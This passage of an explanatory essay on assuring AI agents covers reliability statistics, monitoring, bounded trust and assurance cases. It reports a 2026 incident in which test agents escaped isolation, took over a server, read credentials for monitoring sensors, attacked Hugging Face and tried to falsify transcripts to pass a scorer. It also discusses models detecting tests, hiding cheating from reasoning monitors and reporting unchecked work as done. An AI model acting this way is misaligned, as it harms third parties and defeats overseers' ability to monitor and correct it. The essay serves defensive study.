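With this method, a failure also sharply increases the mileage required. Suppose the car's developers again start out 90% confident and want to claim a rate of about four deaths per billion miles, but one death occurs. They would need 3.9 billion miles, more than three times as many as with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. A company that relied on a proof instead of a long record needs more evidence after a failure that the proof ruled out.

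### Updates and the count

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. AI agents rarely stay the same, because their developers change the language model, instructions and tools. If a new version arrives every 90 days, an agent that does 10,000 tasks a day completes 900,000 with each version. A perfect record for one version supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 300,000 tasks, which is over 30 times the target of one in ten million.

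A strict assessor would restart the count at zero after every update because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, a fix can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much worse the new fault might be than the old one.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much an old record still counts after a change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which together with the 90% prior is just enough to claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver. Its developers then release an update. If they are certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. If they are 99% certain, they need another 19 million miles without a death. If they are only 80% certain, they need about 170 million, which is more than the original version needed. They had strong evidence that the first version met its safety goal, but only a belief that the second is probably no worse. Moving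 the same car to a new city has the same effect, except that the doubt is about the roads instead of the software.

A clean record for payment code may give less confidence after the company replaces the model that uses it, even if the code is unchanged. The old model may always have waited for the bank to answer before sending another request, while the new one sends two at once. If the code has a bug that appears only when two requests for the same invoice arrive together, thousands of clean payments with the old model would not have exposed it. A proof that covers every possible order of requests would still apply.

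### New tasks and shared mistakes

A system's failure rate depends on the work it is given as well as on the system itself. Suppose the invoice agent pays every duplicate invoice it receives, but suppliers send an average of only one duplicate a year. The agent has a 37% chance of getting through its first year without a double payment. If a dishonest supplier then notices the weakness and sends 100 duplicates, the agent will make about 100 times as many double payments as in an average year, even though the agent is unchanged.

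This problem is worse for an agent that reads email than for a car, because a fraudster may send different invoices until one works, while most pedestrians aren't trying to make a car hit them. Even a long record of handling honest invoices correctly can't establish an upper bound on how often the agent will fail when an adversary chooses its inputs.

Failures may also come in groups. Suppose the 10,000 invoices an agent handles in a day use only 50 different layouts, and invoices with the same layout always succeed or fail together. The company then has 50 independent trials instead of 10,000, and a clean day supports a limit of about 6% on the failure rate instead of 0.03%. Real invoices will usually fall between these two cases. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to such cases. It treats the chance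 that a failure follows another failure as a separate unknown, so an assessor doesn't have to assume it equals the ordinary failure rate.

Running many copies of an agent can produce a large record quickly without testing the agent under many conditions. A thousand companies using the same agent could complete 30 million tasks in three days, where one company would need 3,000 days. But those three days might not include the end of a tax year, a change in the bank's software or a new kind of fraud. All the copies share the same model, so if one misreads a new type of invoice, the others probably will too. Their combined record can look excellent until an event affects them all, and a thousand companies may then lose money at once.

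### Failures that nobody records

A clean record can hide failures that no one noticed. For R2 there are few of these, since two payments of the same invoice both appear on the bank statement. For R4 (pay only what the company truly owes) there can be many, because a payment for toner that never arrived may look just like any other.

If people detect only a fraction d of failures, the limit after n apparently clean trials becomes

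3 / (d × n).

Suppose the company discovers only one in ten of its false deliveries. After 5,000 payments without a discovery, it can rule out only rates above 0.6%, or 30 false deliveries a year. It would learn more from a small, careful sample. If a storekeeper checks 300 deliveries chosen at random and every box is there, the company can rule out rates above about 1% without guessing how many frauds it misses. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, the storekeeper would have to check 30,000 deliveries.

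A record can also give too little detail about the failures it includes. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a driverless car's planned movement. It can fail by overriding a safe plan or by allowing a dangerous one. In one of their examples, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two failures of each kind. If the log gave only the total of four failures, an assessor could not tell how many were dangerous plans that the monitor had allowed. Salako and Muhammad show that people can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such a log even when they try to use it cautiously.

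It can be hard to tell whether a monitor's decision was right. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually with a simulation that could itself be wrong. A company whose monitor blocks payments can check more easily, because it can ask the supplier about the invoice before deciding whether the block was a mistake.

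### Tests that a model can recognise

Companies usually test an agent on invented invoices before letting it handle real money. Littlewood and Strigini accept such results as evidence only if the tests are statistically representative of real use. For ordinary software, this mostly means choosing a realistic mix of inputs. The condition is harder to meet for language models, because they sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

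Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and always follows the rules on those, whatever it would do in real use. Only the remaining tests provide evidence about real use, so the limit after n clean tests is

3 / ((1 − r) × n).

If r, the share of tests the model recognises as tests, is 90%, then 30,000 clean tests count as 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no limit at all. Testers can't simply correct for r, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Making the tests more realistic should help, but testers probably won't risk a real £50,000 to find out whether the agent would send it to a criminal.

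A record of real payments mostly avoids this problem, since the invoices and the money are real. But a model that can distinguish a test from real work can certainly distinguish a £90 payment from a £90,000 one. If it behaved differently when more money was at stake, five years of clean £90 payments would be poor evidence of how it would handle the first large one.

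## What monitoring has caught and missed in AI agents

Monitoring an AI agent prevents harm only if somebody notices the alert, understands it and stops the agent in time. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, some of the agents left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitoring had raised two alerts about its agents in the weeks before.

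The incident is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a technical report, and Hugging Face described the intrusion from its side. Three outside researchers also spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

### What OpenAI noticed

OpenAI intended each agent to work without contact with the others. Its security software watched the network and servers for unusual activity. OpenAI also had monitors that read what models write as they reason, but it had mainly used them on its internal coding agents and not on research tests.

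On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking for the file on a server that many agents shared. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw both the notes and the internet access.

On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the shared server. The next day, a security tool flagged related activity. Responders traced the activity to a test and saw that the agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call staff said nobody needed to stop it.

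The agents' activity overloaded the server on July 4. After another alert on July 5, responders discovered the takeover, shut the server down and rebuilt it with new restrictions. The tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and responders in June.

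Agents reached the internet again on July 8 and Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

An alert on July 19 about unusual account activity on its own systems led OpenAI to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. At first nobody connected the alert with the intrusion, which Hugging Face had disclosed three days earlier. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigation had turned up. As Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026),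 Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI made the connection.

The alert of July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and the agents were still active almost five hours later. In that time, they read 956 of OpenAI's passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for its security tool's sensors. An enforcement monitor's guarantee holds only if the agent cannot alter the monitor, and an agent with the monitor's credentials may be able to alter it.

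### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face caught the same agents faster. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its detection system uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise, and several signals together exposed the intrusion. This is the main argument for monitoring sequences of actions, since each step may look ordinary, as with the medical evacuation agent whose calls were all acceptable on their own.

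The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on a Saturday. According to Dubach, who summarises the company's later findings on his website, Hugging Face cut off their access on the Monday. OpenAI reports that by then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, taken production credentials and downloaded four private collections of source code.

The agents did less damage to customers than that access might have allowed. Schneier relays in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the kind of test they were trying to pass. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests alerts had been slower at weekends.

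The dates in these accounts give the following delays:

| What the agents did | Who noticed, and when | Delay | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began leaving each other messages, May 12 | An OpenAI team, around May 26 | About two weeks | Agents had reached the internet without permission |
| Took control of a shared server, June 26 | OpenAI: an alert on June 27, but staff discovered the takeover on July 5 | One day to the alert, nine to the discovery | The server had failed |
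| Reached the internet again, July 8 | OpenAI, through an alert about other activity on July 19 | 11 days | They had broken into Hugging Face |
| Entered Hugging Face's production systems, July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 13 | About two days | They had taken credentials and private code |
| The same intrusion | OpenAI, July 20 | Nine days | Hugging Face had ended it and disclosed it |

In June, the alert came after a day, and it took another eight days to understand what it meant. A more sensitive detector would not have helped the staff who looked at the evidence on June 27 and let the test continue.

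Software agents can do a lot even in two days. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between July 9 and July 13, or roughly three a minute. On July 11, agents shared leaked credentials with one another 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak from the company's production systems.

### Reading what a model writes as it reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Another model can read this text alongside the actions and raise an alarm.

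Monitoring an agent's reasoning is appealing because it may reveal a purpose that the actions leave unclear. Suppose the invoice agent looks up the email address of every manager. It might be looking for someone who can approve a £640 payment, or for someone to impersonate. The action is the same in both cases, but the reasoning may differ. The reasoning may also describe a plan before the agent takes the first harmful step, when a monitor that sees only actions would have nothing to report.

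The agents in the Hugging Face incident were very open in their reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. One agent wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the message board. A monitor with the information that the agents were supposed to be isolated could have flagged this message as a very clear sign that they were not.

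OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible given how open the agents were. But the claim concerns an incident OpenAI had already studied closely, and the company says hindsight has made it better at finding this kind of behaviour. It is harder to know how well the monitors would catch other kinds. An alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one in June.

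OpenAI has changed that response too. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and someone is on duty day and night to receive the most serious alerts. If the teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. This rule would have required staff who were unsure in June to stop the test. Even so, agents working at the average pace would take about 170 actions in an hour.

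Whether such a rule is workable depends on how many alarms are false. Suppose a monitor checks a million runs, ten of which are dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. Staff then receive about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real. Reviewing them at half an hour each takes about 500 hours, and people who have just dismissed 100 in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one harmless run in 100,000, there would be about ten false alarms and nine real ones.

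Written reasoning is also incomplete evidence, because a model can act on something it never writes down. If developers penalise a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. An explicit plan to deceive somebody is therefore a good reason to stop an agent, but the absence of such a plan from its reasoning is a much weaker reason to trust it.

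### Checking actions before they happen

OpenAI also offers users of its coding agent a second model that reviews any action needing elevated permission before the agent carries it out. This reviewer can block the action or refer it to the user, so it is an enforcement monitor, but nobody has proved its judgements correct. The agents in the July tests ran without it. When OpenAI later tried the reviewer on some runs from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.

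"Most" may be good enough if the first flag stops the run. If a reviewer catches each dangerous action with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, it misses all k dangerous actions in a run with probability

(1 − q)ᵏ.

With q at 60% and five dangerous actions, that is about 1%. A long attack gives a reviewer many chances.

The calculation has the same weakness as the one about the clerk and the scale at the loading bay. A reviewer that misunderstands one step may misunderstand the next for the same reason. The reviewer also has only one chance to stop harm that takes a single action, such as the invoice agent sending £50,000 to a criminal.

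OpenAI also found that giving its models the instructions and software it uses in its products made them much less likely to attack systems outside the test, in some experiments by a factor of more than 100. This supports OpenAI's view that the July tests were unlike ordinary use. But the improvement came from the agents' behavior rather than from monitoring.

### Records that agents tried to change

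Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents had received impossible tasks and wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had done the task, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

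OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a second record that the agents could not reach. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include checking its claims. Either way, the attempts are a reason to record the invoice agent's payments somewhere the agent can't reach.

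The two investigations also differ about motive. OpenAI describes agents that were looking for the solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Both teams had access to the agents' actions and private reasoning, so people can disagree about why an agent did something even when they have a very full record.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. Their data missed a small part of the agents' communication, and the transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where marked in the text. They did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident, so the account of who saw what inside OpenAI, and when, comes from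 OpenAI. Hugging Face's account does support the dates of the intrusion itself.

### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

The invoice agent's report that it has paid invoice 119 does not prove that the payment went through. If the agent wrongly believes it did, it will sincerely report a payment that never happened. If training rewarded the agent for appearing to succeed, it may have another reason to report success.

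Honest confusion is probably the more common problem in office work. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, observe that agents operating ordinary applications often announce success too early, treating the announcement as if it were the change itself. Their system, TaskVM, does not let the agent close its own task. A separate verifier, which shares none of the agent's reasoning, looks at fresh images of the screen and accepts the task only if

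(S_observed ⊨ S_desired) ∧ (S_observed ⊨ S_preserve).

S_observed is what the applications now display, S_desired is what the user wanted to change, S_preserve is what had to stay the same, and ⊨ means "satisfies". For invoice 119, S_desired might be that the bank statement lists a £90 payment to the right supplier, and S_preserve might be that no other payment has changed.

The verifier also requires evidence that the agent made the change during this task. Otherwise the agent could point to a £90 payment from last month and claim success without doing anything.

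In automated tests on 36 tasks, TaskVM met more of the requirements than agents that worked from a plan, but it used more computation. In a separate study, 37 participants trusted TaskVM more than a chat interface, even though the researchers had made both produce the same results. That finding is about how people feel about checked work and doesn't show whether the extra trust was justified.

Even an independent verifier can check only the information it can access, so it helps much more with R2 (never pay the same invoice twice) than with R4 (pay only what the company truly owes).

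### How often work goes unchecked

Programming is a good place to look for unchecked work, because an agent can often test what it has written. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) examined 45 of their own sessions with coding agents from April to October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes of work and looked for any independent check, such as a test run, after the agent's last code change.

An estimated 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent changed code ended without a check (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of the 322 to-do list items that agents marked as complete after changing code, 186 (57.8%) had no check in between.

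Code counted as "unverified" may still have worked perfectly, and the developer may have tested it later. The estimate also depends on the software used to identify checks. The uncorrected figure ranged from 25.1% to 42.1% across four versions of that software, and the researchers used an audit to correct for its mistakes. One team's sessions can't establish how often agents elsewhere leave their work unchecked. But they do show that agents can report a large share of everyday work as done without checking it, even with no attacker and no impossible task.

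The study also found problems with the records. In 1.1% of cases, an agent's request to change a file never succeeded, so a monitor that counted requests would have recorded changes that were never made. Nineteen of the 45 sessions lasted more than a day, and a tool that could replay only two megabytes of each session would have missed almost half of the data. Sixteen sessions contained text that looked like passwords or keys, so a company that keeps full records of its agents' activity for later checks may also be storing credentials that a thief could use.

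### Where the checking goes

People use agents partly so that they don't have to watch every step. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that this moves the work of checking without removing it. Before the agent acts, someone has to decide what it may touch and which actions need confirmation. While it runs, the system has to keep enough evidence for someone to intervene. Afterwards, someone has to check the result, repair any damage and deal with complaints.

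At the company with the invoice agent, a clerk who used to compare each bill with its delivery note might now write permissions, answer alerts and try to recover money paid to the wrong supplier. This may well be less work than reading 5,000 invoices a year, but the clerk now does some of it after the money has gone. Shi and DiFranzo stress that a request for confirmation is useful only before an action that is hard to undo. They also warn that constant requests teach people to approve without thinking, so they would place the checks where mistakes are serious or the agent is uncertain.

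A study of 63 documents, including 46 research papers, examined which of these arrangements developers describe publicly. Forty of the documents clearly showed the agent's tools, and 37 clearly showed records of its actions. Only six made clear where a person or rule could stop the agent, and only four made clear whether the checker was independent of it. Two made clear how anyone could repair a mistake, and one made clear how an affected person could challenge an action, as a supplier would need to do if the agent kept rejecting a valid invoice.

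Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with a lot of technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and developers may have controls they don't describe. The counts don't show how common or effective such controls are. Still, the imbalance resembles what happened at OpenAI, where investigators could use records to reconstruct months of activity in detail, but nobody had stopped the agents in time.

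### What incidents cannot tell us

A single incident can prove that something is possible. The July 2026 incident showed that hundreds of agents can coordinate an attack that nobody asked for, and that a company can receive several warnings about its own agents and still learn of the result from the victim.

One incident can't establish how often such incidents happen. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 700 that joined the attack were perhaps 1% to 3% of them. That figure is not a reliable estimate for agents in general, because OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards and had trained the model behind most of the attack to be highly persistent. The agents also recruited one another, so the 700 cases are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

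Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Companies might therefore see far less of this behaviour if they give agents only tasks they can complete, and more if they often give them impossible ones.

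Known detection delays are biased towards short ones, because they exclude incidents that nobody has detected yet. Hugging Face happened to have a system that could recognise the intrusion. If the agents had entered a company without one, the public might still not know about it.

Finding the cause takes longer still. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants outside investigators to establish whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would prevent it.

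To estimate how often agents misbehave, a developer has to examine ordinary runs as well as the ones that caused trouble. OpenAI has started to do this with millions of past runs. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, it found that unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant overall, while the more serious kinds rose sharply. These figures show frequency better than any single incident does, but OpenAI got them largely by reading the models' written reasoning, so they leave out anything a model did without writing down why.

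## Bounded trust and the case for relying on a system

The company still has to decide how much to rely on the invoice agent. It can prove that its payment code keeps R1 (no payment over £500 without recorded approval) and R2 (never pay the same invoice twice). It can't prove R4 (pay only what the company truly owes), and a clean year is only modest evidence that the next one will be clean. A sensible company would probably rely on the agent for some payments, up to some amount, and keep checking.

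Bounded trust is reliance of this kind. It has limits of scope, stakes and time, and it ends if the evidence turns against the system. To write it down, the company has to make five decisions:

| Part | What the company might decide |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent pays invoices in pounds from the 60 suppliers already on file |
| Stakes | It can pay out at most £5,000 a day |
| Duration | 90 days, or until somebody changes its model, tools or instructions |
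| Evidence required | A checked proof of R1 and R2 for the payment code, and a storekeeper's count of 300 random deliveries |
| Grounds for withdrawal | A double payment on the bank statement, two missing deliveries in a month, or an hour without a signal from the monitor |

"Bounded trust" has no settled definition. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) defines trust as bounded authorisation, made up of the role a user gives an agent, the goal the user sets and the evidence the agent may act on. A monitor then estimates how far the agent has drifted from each. This definition sets no limit on losses. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) uses the term "bounded delegation" instead, and argues that an agent's authority should shrink as the evidence gets thinner.

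The closest match to the five parts is a draft standard for banks. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that a bank make a "bounded claim" about each agent it uses, in the form

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}.

D is a particular deployment, and S(D) is its scope, which covers its level of autonomy, its field of work, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. E is the evidence, F is a set of conditions the agent has to pass, V is how long the claim lasts and what would void it, and I is who issued it. The controls include limits on transactions, so the profile covers all five parts of bounded trust. An agent that fails any condition in F gets no profile, however good its average performance. But a profile is a claim about an agent, and somebody else has to decide whether to rely on it.

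### Trust, trustworthiness and autonomy

Trustworthiness is a property of a system, while trust is something that people do. The company could reasonably give an agent it thinks poorly of £20 a week to spend on stationery. It could also refuse a larger budget to a trustworthy agent because nobody has evidence that the agent is trustworthy.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe into four kinds: the system is unable to cause one, people control it well enough to prevent one, it could cause one but is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first two kinds of argument can succeed even if the system is hostile.

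Companies already give employees a lot of authority without proofs. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that professional responsibility, careers and penalties help restrain employees, and that agents don't respond to these as people do. In *Agentic AI Software Engineer*, Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) similarly think developers accept a colleague's code partly because there is somebody to blame, or to ask, if it goes wrong. For code written by AI, Roychoudhury and colleagues would rely more on tests, inferred specifications, proofs and filters.

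Bounded autonomy limits what a system can do, not how much people rely on it. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (2026) defines a bounded agent as one for which people fix in advance what it can see, which tools it can use, what it can affect and when it must stop. The agent also can't escape these limits by delegating work. Suppose the invoice agent may only draft payments, and a clerk sends every draft without reading it. The company has bounded the agent's autonomy but not its own trust in the agent. Conversely, an agent that trades freely with pretend money has a lot of autonomy, but nobody relies on it.

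Fettke and Reisig use the term continuous trust for a related idea, which is that outsiders should be able to judge each process as it unfolds. An observer compares the system's records with a model of the processes that its owners intended, and this works only if the records also match the world. Their seven groups of processes cover every way in which the world, the records and the model can agree or differ:

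| In the world | In the records | In the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Toner arrives, a clerk signs for it and the agent pays |
| No | Yes | Yes | A clerk signs for toner that never arrived |
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent pays a bill twice, and the log shows both payments |
| Yes | No | Yes | Toner has arrived, but the clerk hasn't signed for it yet |
| No | Yes | No | The log shows a second payment that the bank never made |
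| Yes | No | No | The agent pays a bill twice, and the log shows one payment |
| No | No | Yes | The rules allow payment in instalments, but no supplier has asked for it |

Fettke and Reisig consider only the top row ideal and treat the other six as signs of a fault. This seems too strict for an unused payment option or a signature that is a minute late. A more serious problem is that an observer has only the records and the model, which aren't enough to fill in the first column.

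One of their rules for a shop's refund department requires staff to eventually accept or reject every claim. They list a claim that nobody ever handles among the violations an observer can detect. But the rule is a liveness property, so an observer can't rule out that staff will handle the claim later, and the shop would need to add a deadline before anyone could detect a violation.

Continuous trust helps people find out that something has gone wrong. It doesn't limit how much the company loses before they find out, so the company also needs a cap on losses.

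### What a spending cap guarantees

Suppose the payment code never lets the agent pay out more than £5,000 in any 24 hours, and the company always discovers and stops a misbehaving agent within three days. The most it can lose is

£5,000 × 3 = £15,000.

The limit is the same even if the agent is confused, hostile or under a criminal's control, and people can work out the limit without understanding the agent.

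If the cap resets at midnight, however, an agent that starts to misbehave on Monday evening and stops 72 hours later can use four daily allowances, or £20,000. The three days also have to include the time it takes to act on an alert. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had taken control of a server, and a similar delay could lose this company £45,000. If nobody notices, the agent could pay criminals £450,000 over the 90 days. The company could limit that loss by also capping the 90-day total at, say, £100,000.

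Now suppose the company runs 100 such agents. If they all fail together, it can lose

100 × £15,000 = £1.5 million.

Whether agents fail together makes little difference to the average loss but a large difference to the chance of the worst loss. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and losing the full £15,000. The average total loss is £15,000 a year either way. The chance that all 100 fail in the same year is 10⁻²⁰⁰ if their failures are independent, but 1% if they all fail from the same fault.

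Shared faults are likely when agents run on the same platform. For example, Hsu and colleagues describe a template that grants too many permissions, which would affect every agent at once and might not appear in any individual agent's profile. They propose a separate profile for the platform, with a ceiling on what any agent on it can do. If one agent exceeds this ceiling, the profiles of all the others become void.

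The company can also cap total spending at £40,000 a day across all 100 agents, which reduces the worst loss to £120,000. A single agent can still spend £5,000 on a busy day, as long as most of the others spend little.

All these figures assume that the cap works, so it must meet the same conditions as any enforcement monitor. They also count only money that leaves through the payment code. The agent negotiates with suppliers by email, so it might agree to buy £200,000 of toner without making a payment. If a court held the company to that agreement, the cap would not have limited the company's liability.

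### Harms that a cap doesn't limit

Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by whether people can reverse them. Drafting a letter is fully reversible. Sending money and changing permissions are irreversible, and changing permissions also increases what an agent can do next.

A payment of £90 to the wrong person may be irreversible, but the company will survive it. Bounded trust fails when a single action could do more irreversible harm than anyone would accept, such as giving a fatal dose of a drug, because withdrawing trust afterwards is too late. People can demand much stronger evidence before the first action, or leave the action to a human. Sometimes they can also make the action reversible. For example, the company could hold each payment for a day before it goes to the bank, so that somebody has a chance to cancel it.

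The damage from leaked information is harder to limit, because it depends little on how much is leaked. The most the company will pay for a box of toner, £400, fits into nine bits, so no practical limit on the length of the agent's emails would keep it secret. Once the supplier knows the number, the company can't take it back. The company can limit what the agent can read, and it can change passwords often so that leaked ones stop working. Hsu and colleagues record the sensitivity of an agent's data alongside its level of autonomy, since an agent that can only read may still be dangerous.

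Many small harms can add up without any of them triggering an alarm for large errors. Suppose the agent overpays each invoice by 50p. Over 5,000 payments the company loses £2,500, which it might never notice, and 1,000 companies with the same agent would lose £2.5 million between them. Checking invoices at random would help, and the more widespread the error, the easier it is to find. Checking one invoice is enough if the agent overpays them all, but if it overpays one in 200, the company needs to check about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding a case.

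Some small harms also fall on other people. If the agent pays small suppliers a week late, the company might even gain from it, so the company would see no reason in its own accounts to withdraw its trust. Somebody therefore has to deliberately count the losses to people outside the company.

The most worrying case is an agent that behaves well until the stakes rise, because the company might use its clean record on small payments to justify a bigger budget.

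### Raising authority in stages

The usual response to these problems is to increase an agent's authority gradually. The company might start with a cap of £500 a day, raise it to £1,000 after 90 days without trouble, and raise it to £5,000 after a year. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* argues that authority should move in both directions, so an agent would lose some of it if the evidence got worse.

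Stages work well against carelessness. If the agent has a fault that appears in the first month, the company loses at most £1,500 instead of £15,000. Stages work much less well against an agent that waits to misbehave until it reaches the top stage. The final cap therefore has to be a loss the company could bear, whatever happened at the earlier stages.

The company can also collect evidence about large payments without risking the money. The agent could propose real payments of £50,000 for a manager to check and send. A bank in Vietnam similarly ran an agent to screen new customers but didn't let it make any decisions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) reports that the agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A badly configured rule had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

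This evidence is only as good as the manager's checking. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by how people actually supervise it, not by what the settings require. If the log shows that managers approve everything within seconds, the agent has the same higher level of autonomy as it would without them. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting proposals that are wrong but harmless, to measure how many the managers catch.

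Tuan and Sanyal propose that each level of autonomy should demand more verification. They have four levels, from L0, where an agent only makes suggestions, to L3, where it acts alone within its limits and reports afterwards. If Λ is the level, S(Λ) the set of test scenarios and θ(Λ) the pass mark, they require that

Λⱼ > Λᵢ ⇒ |S(Λⱼ)| > |S(Λᵢ)| and θ(Λⱼ) > θ(Λᵢ).

A more autonomous agent must face more scenarios and pass a larger share of them. The paper calls this an axiom of its design and does not claim to have proved it. The two requirements belong together because a higher pass mark means little without more tests. An agent needs about 60 tests without a failure to support a claim that its failure rate is below 5%, and about 300 to support a claim that it is below 1%.

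What the tests cover matters as well as how many there are. The scenarios that Tuan and Sanyal's method generated covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements in their pilot, and thousands more wouldn't help if they all missed the same requirements. Demanding more evidence for more autonomy is a good default, but other factors matter too. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent with no human supervision but a well-tested safe state may be safer than one that depends on a bored supervisor. The possible damage also matters, so an agent that can move £5 million should probably face harder tests than one that can move £50, even if a person approves every payment.

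### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

By now the company has a proof, a monitor, some counts and a cap. An assurance case combines them into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries.

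An assurance case starts with a claim. The company might claim that, for the next 90 days, it is acceptably safe to let the invoice agent pay up to £5,000 a day from one account. Smaller claims support this one, and each needs evidence. A good case also records the doubts that could defeat each claim, which specialists call defeaters, and what the company has done about them.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt | Response |
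|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay over £500 without approval | A checked proof about the payment code | The agent might record its own approvals | A proof that its permissions don't let it write approvals |
| The company never pays an invoice twice | A proof that assumes the bank refuses repeats | The bank might accept one | A monitor that reads the bank statement every day |
| Goods are missing for fewer than 1% of payments | A storekeeper checked 300 random deliveries and found them all | Suppliers may start to cheat | 25 more random checks every week |
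| Any other payment error costs at most £15,000 | The cap, and a trial in which staff found planted errors within three days | The agent might order goods by email | A written notice to suppliers that only managers can place orders |

The argument is the reasoning that connects these claims to the main one. In this example, the argument might be that the proofs exclude two kinds of bad payment, the counts show that a third is rare, and the cap limits the cost of everything else. The argument is often the weakest part of a case, because every claim in the table could be true and the agent could still harm the company, for example by insulting its largest customer.

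One advantage of bounded trust over a simple yes or no is that the company can narrow its claim when it can't answer a doubt. If staff took a week to find some of the planted errors, for example, the company could reduce the cap to about £2,100 a day and keep the worst loss near £15,000.

The company could also write a persuasive case for a bad agent, because people who want to use a system tend to look for evidence in its favour. To address this, Hsu and colleagues label evidence by how independent it is. At the lowest level, a bank compiles its own documents and settings, and nobody tests the agent. At the next level, the bank runs its own tests. At the highest, a qualified outsider runs the tests and signs the report.

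### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case can go out of date as soon as somebody changes the system. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework with three phases to deal with this:

1. Before the system runs, engineers prove what they can and build the case. They label the claims that depend on assumptions or on later evidence.
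2. While it runs, monitors check those assumptions and track a confidence score for each claim. If an assumption fails, or confidence drops below a threshold such as 0.95, the claim reopens.
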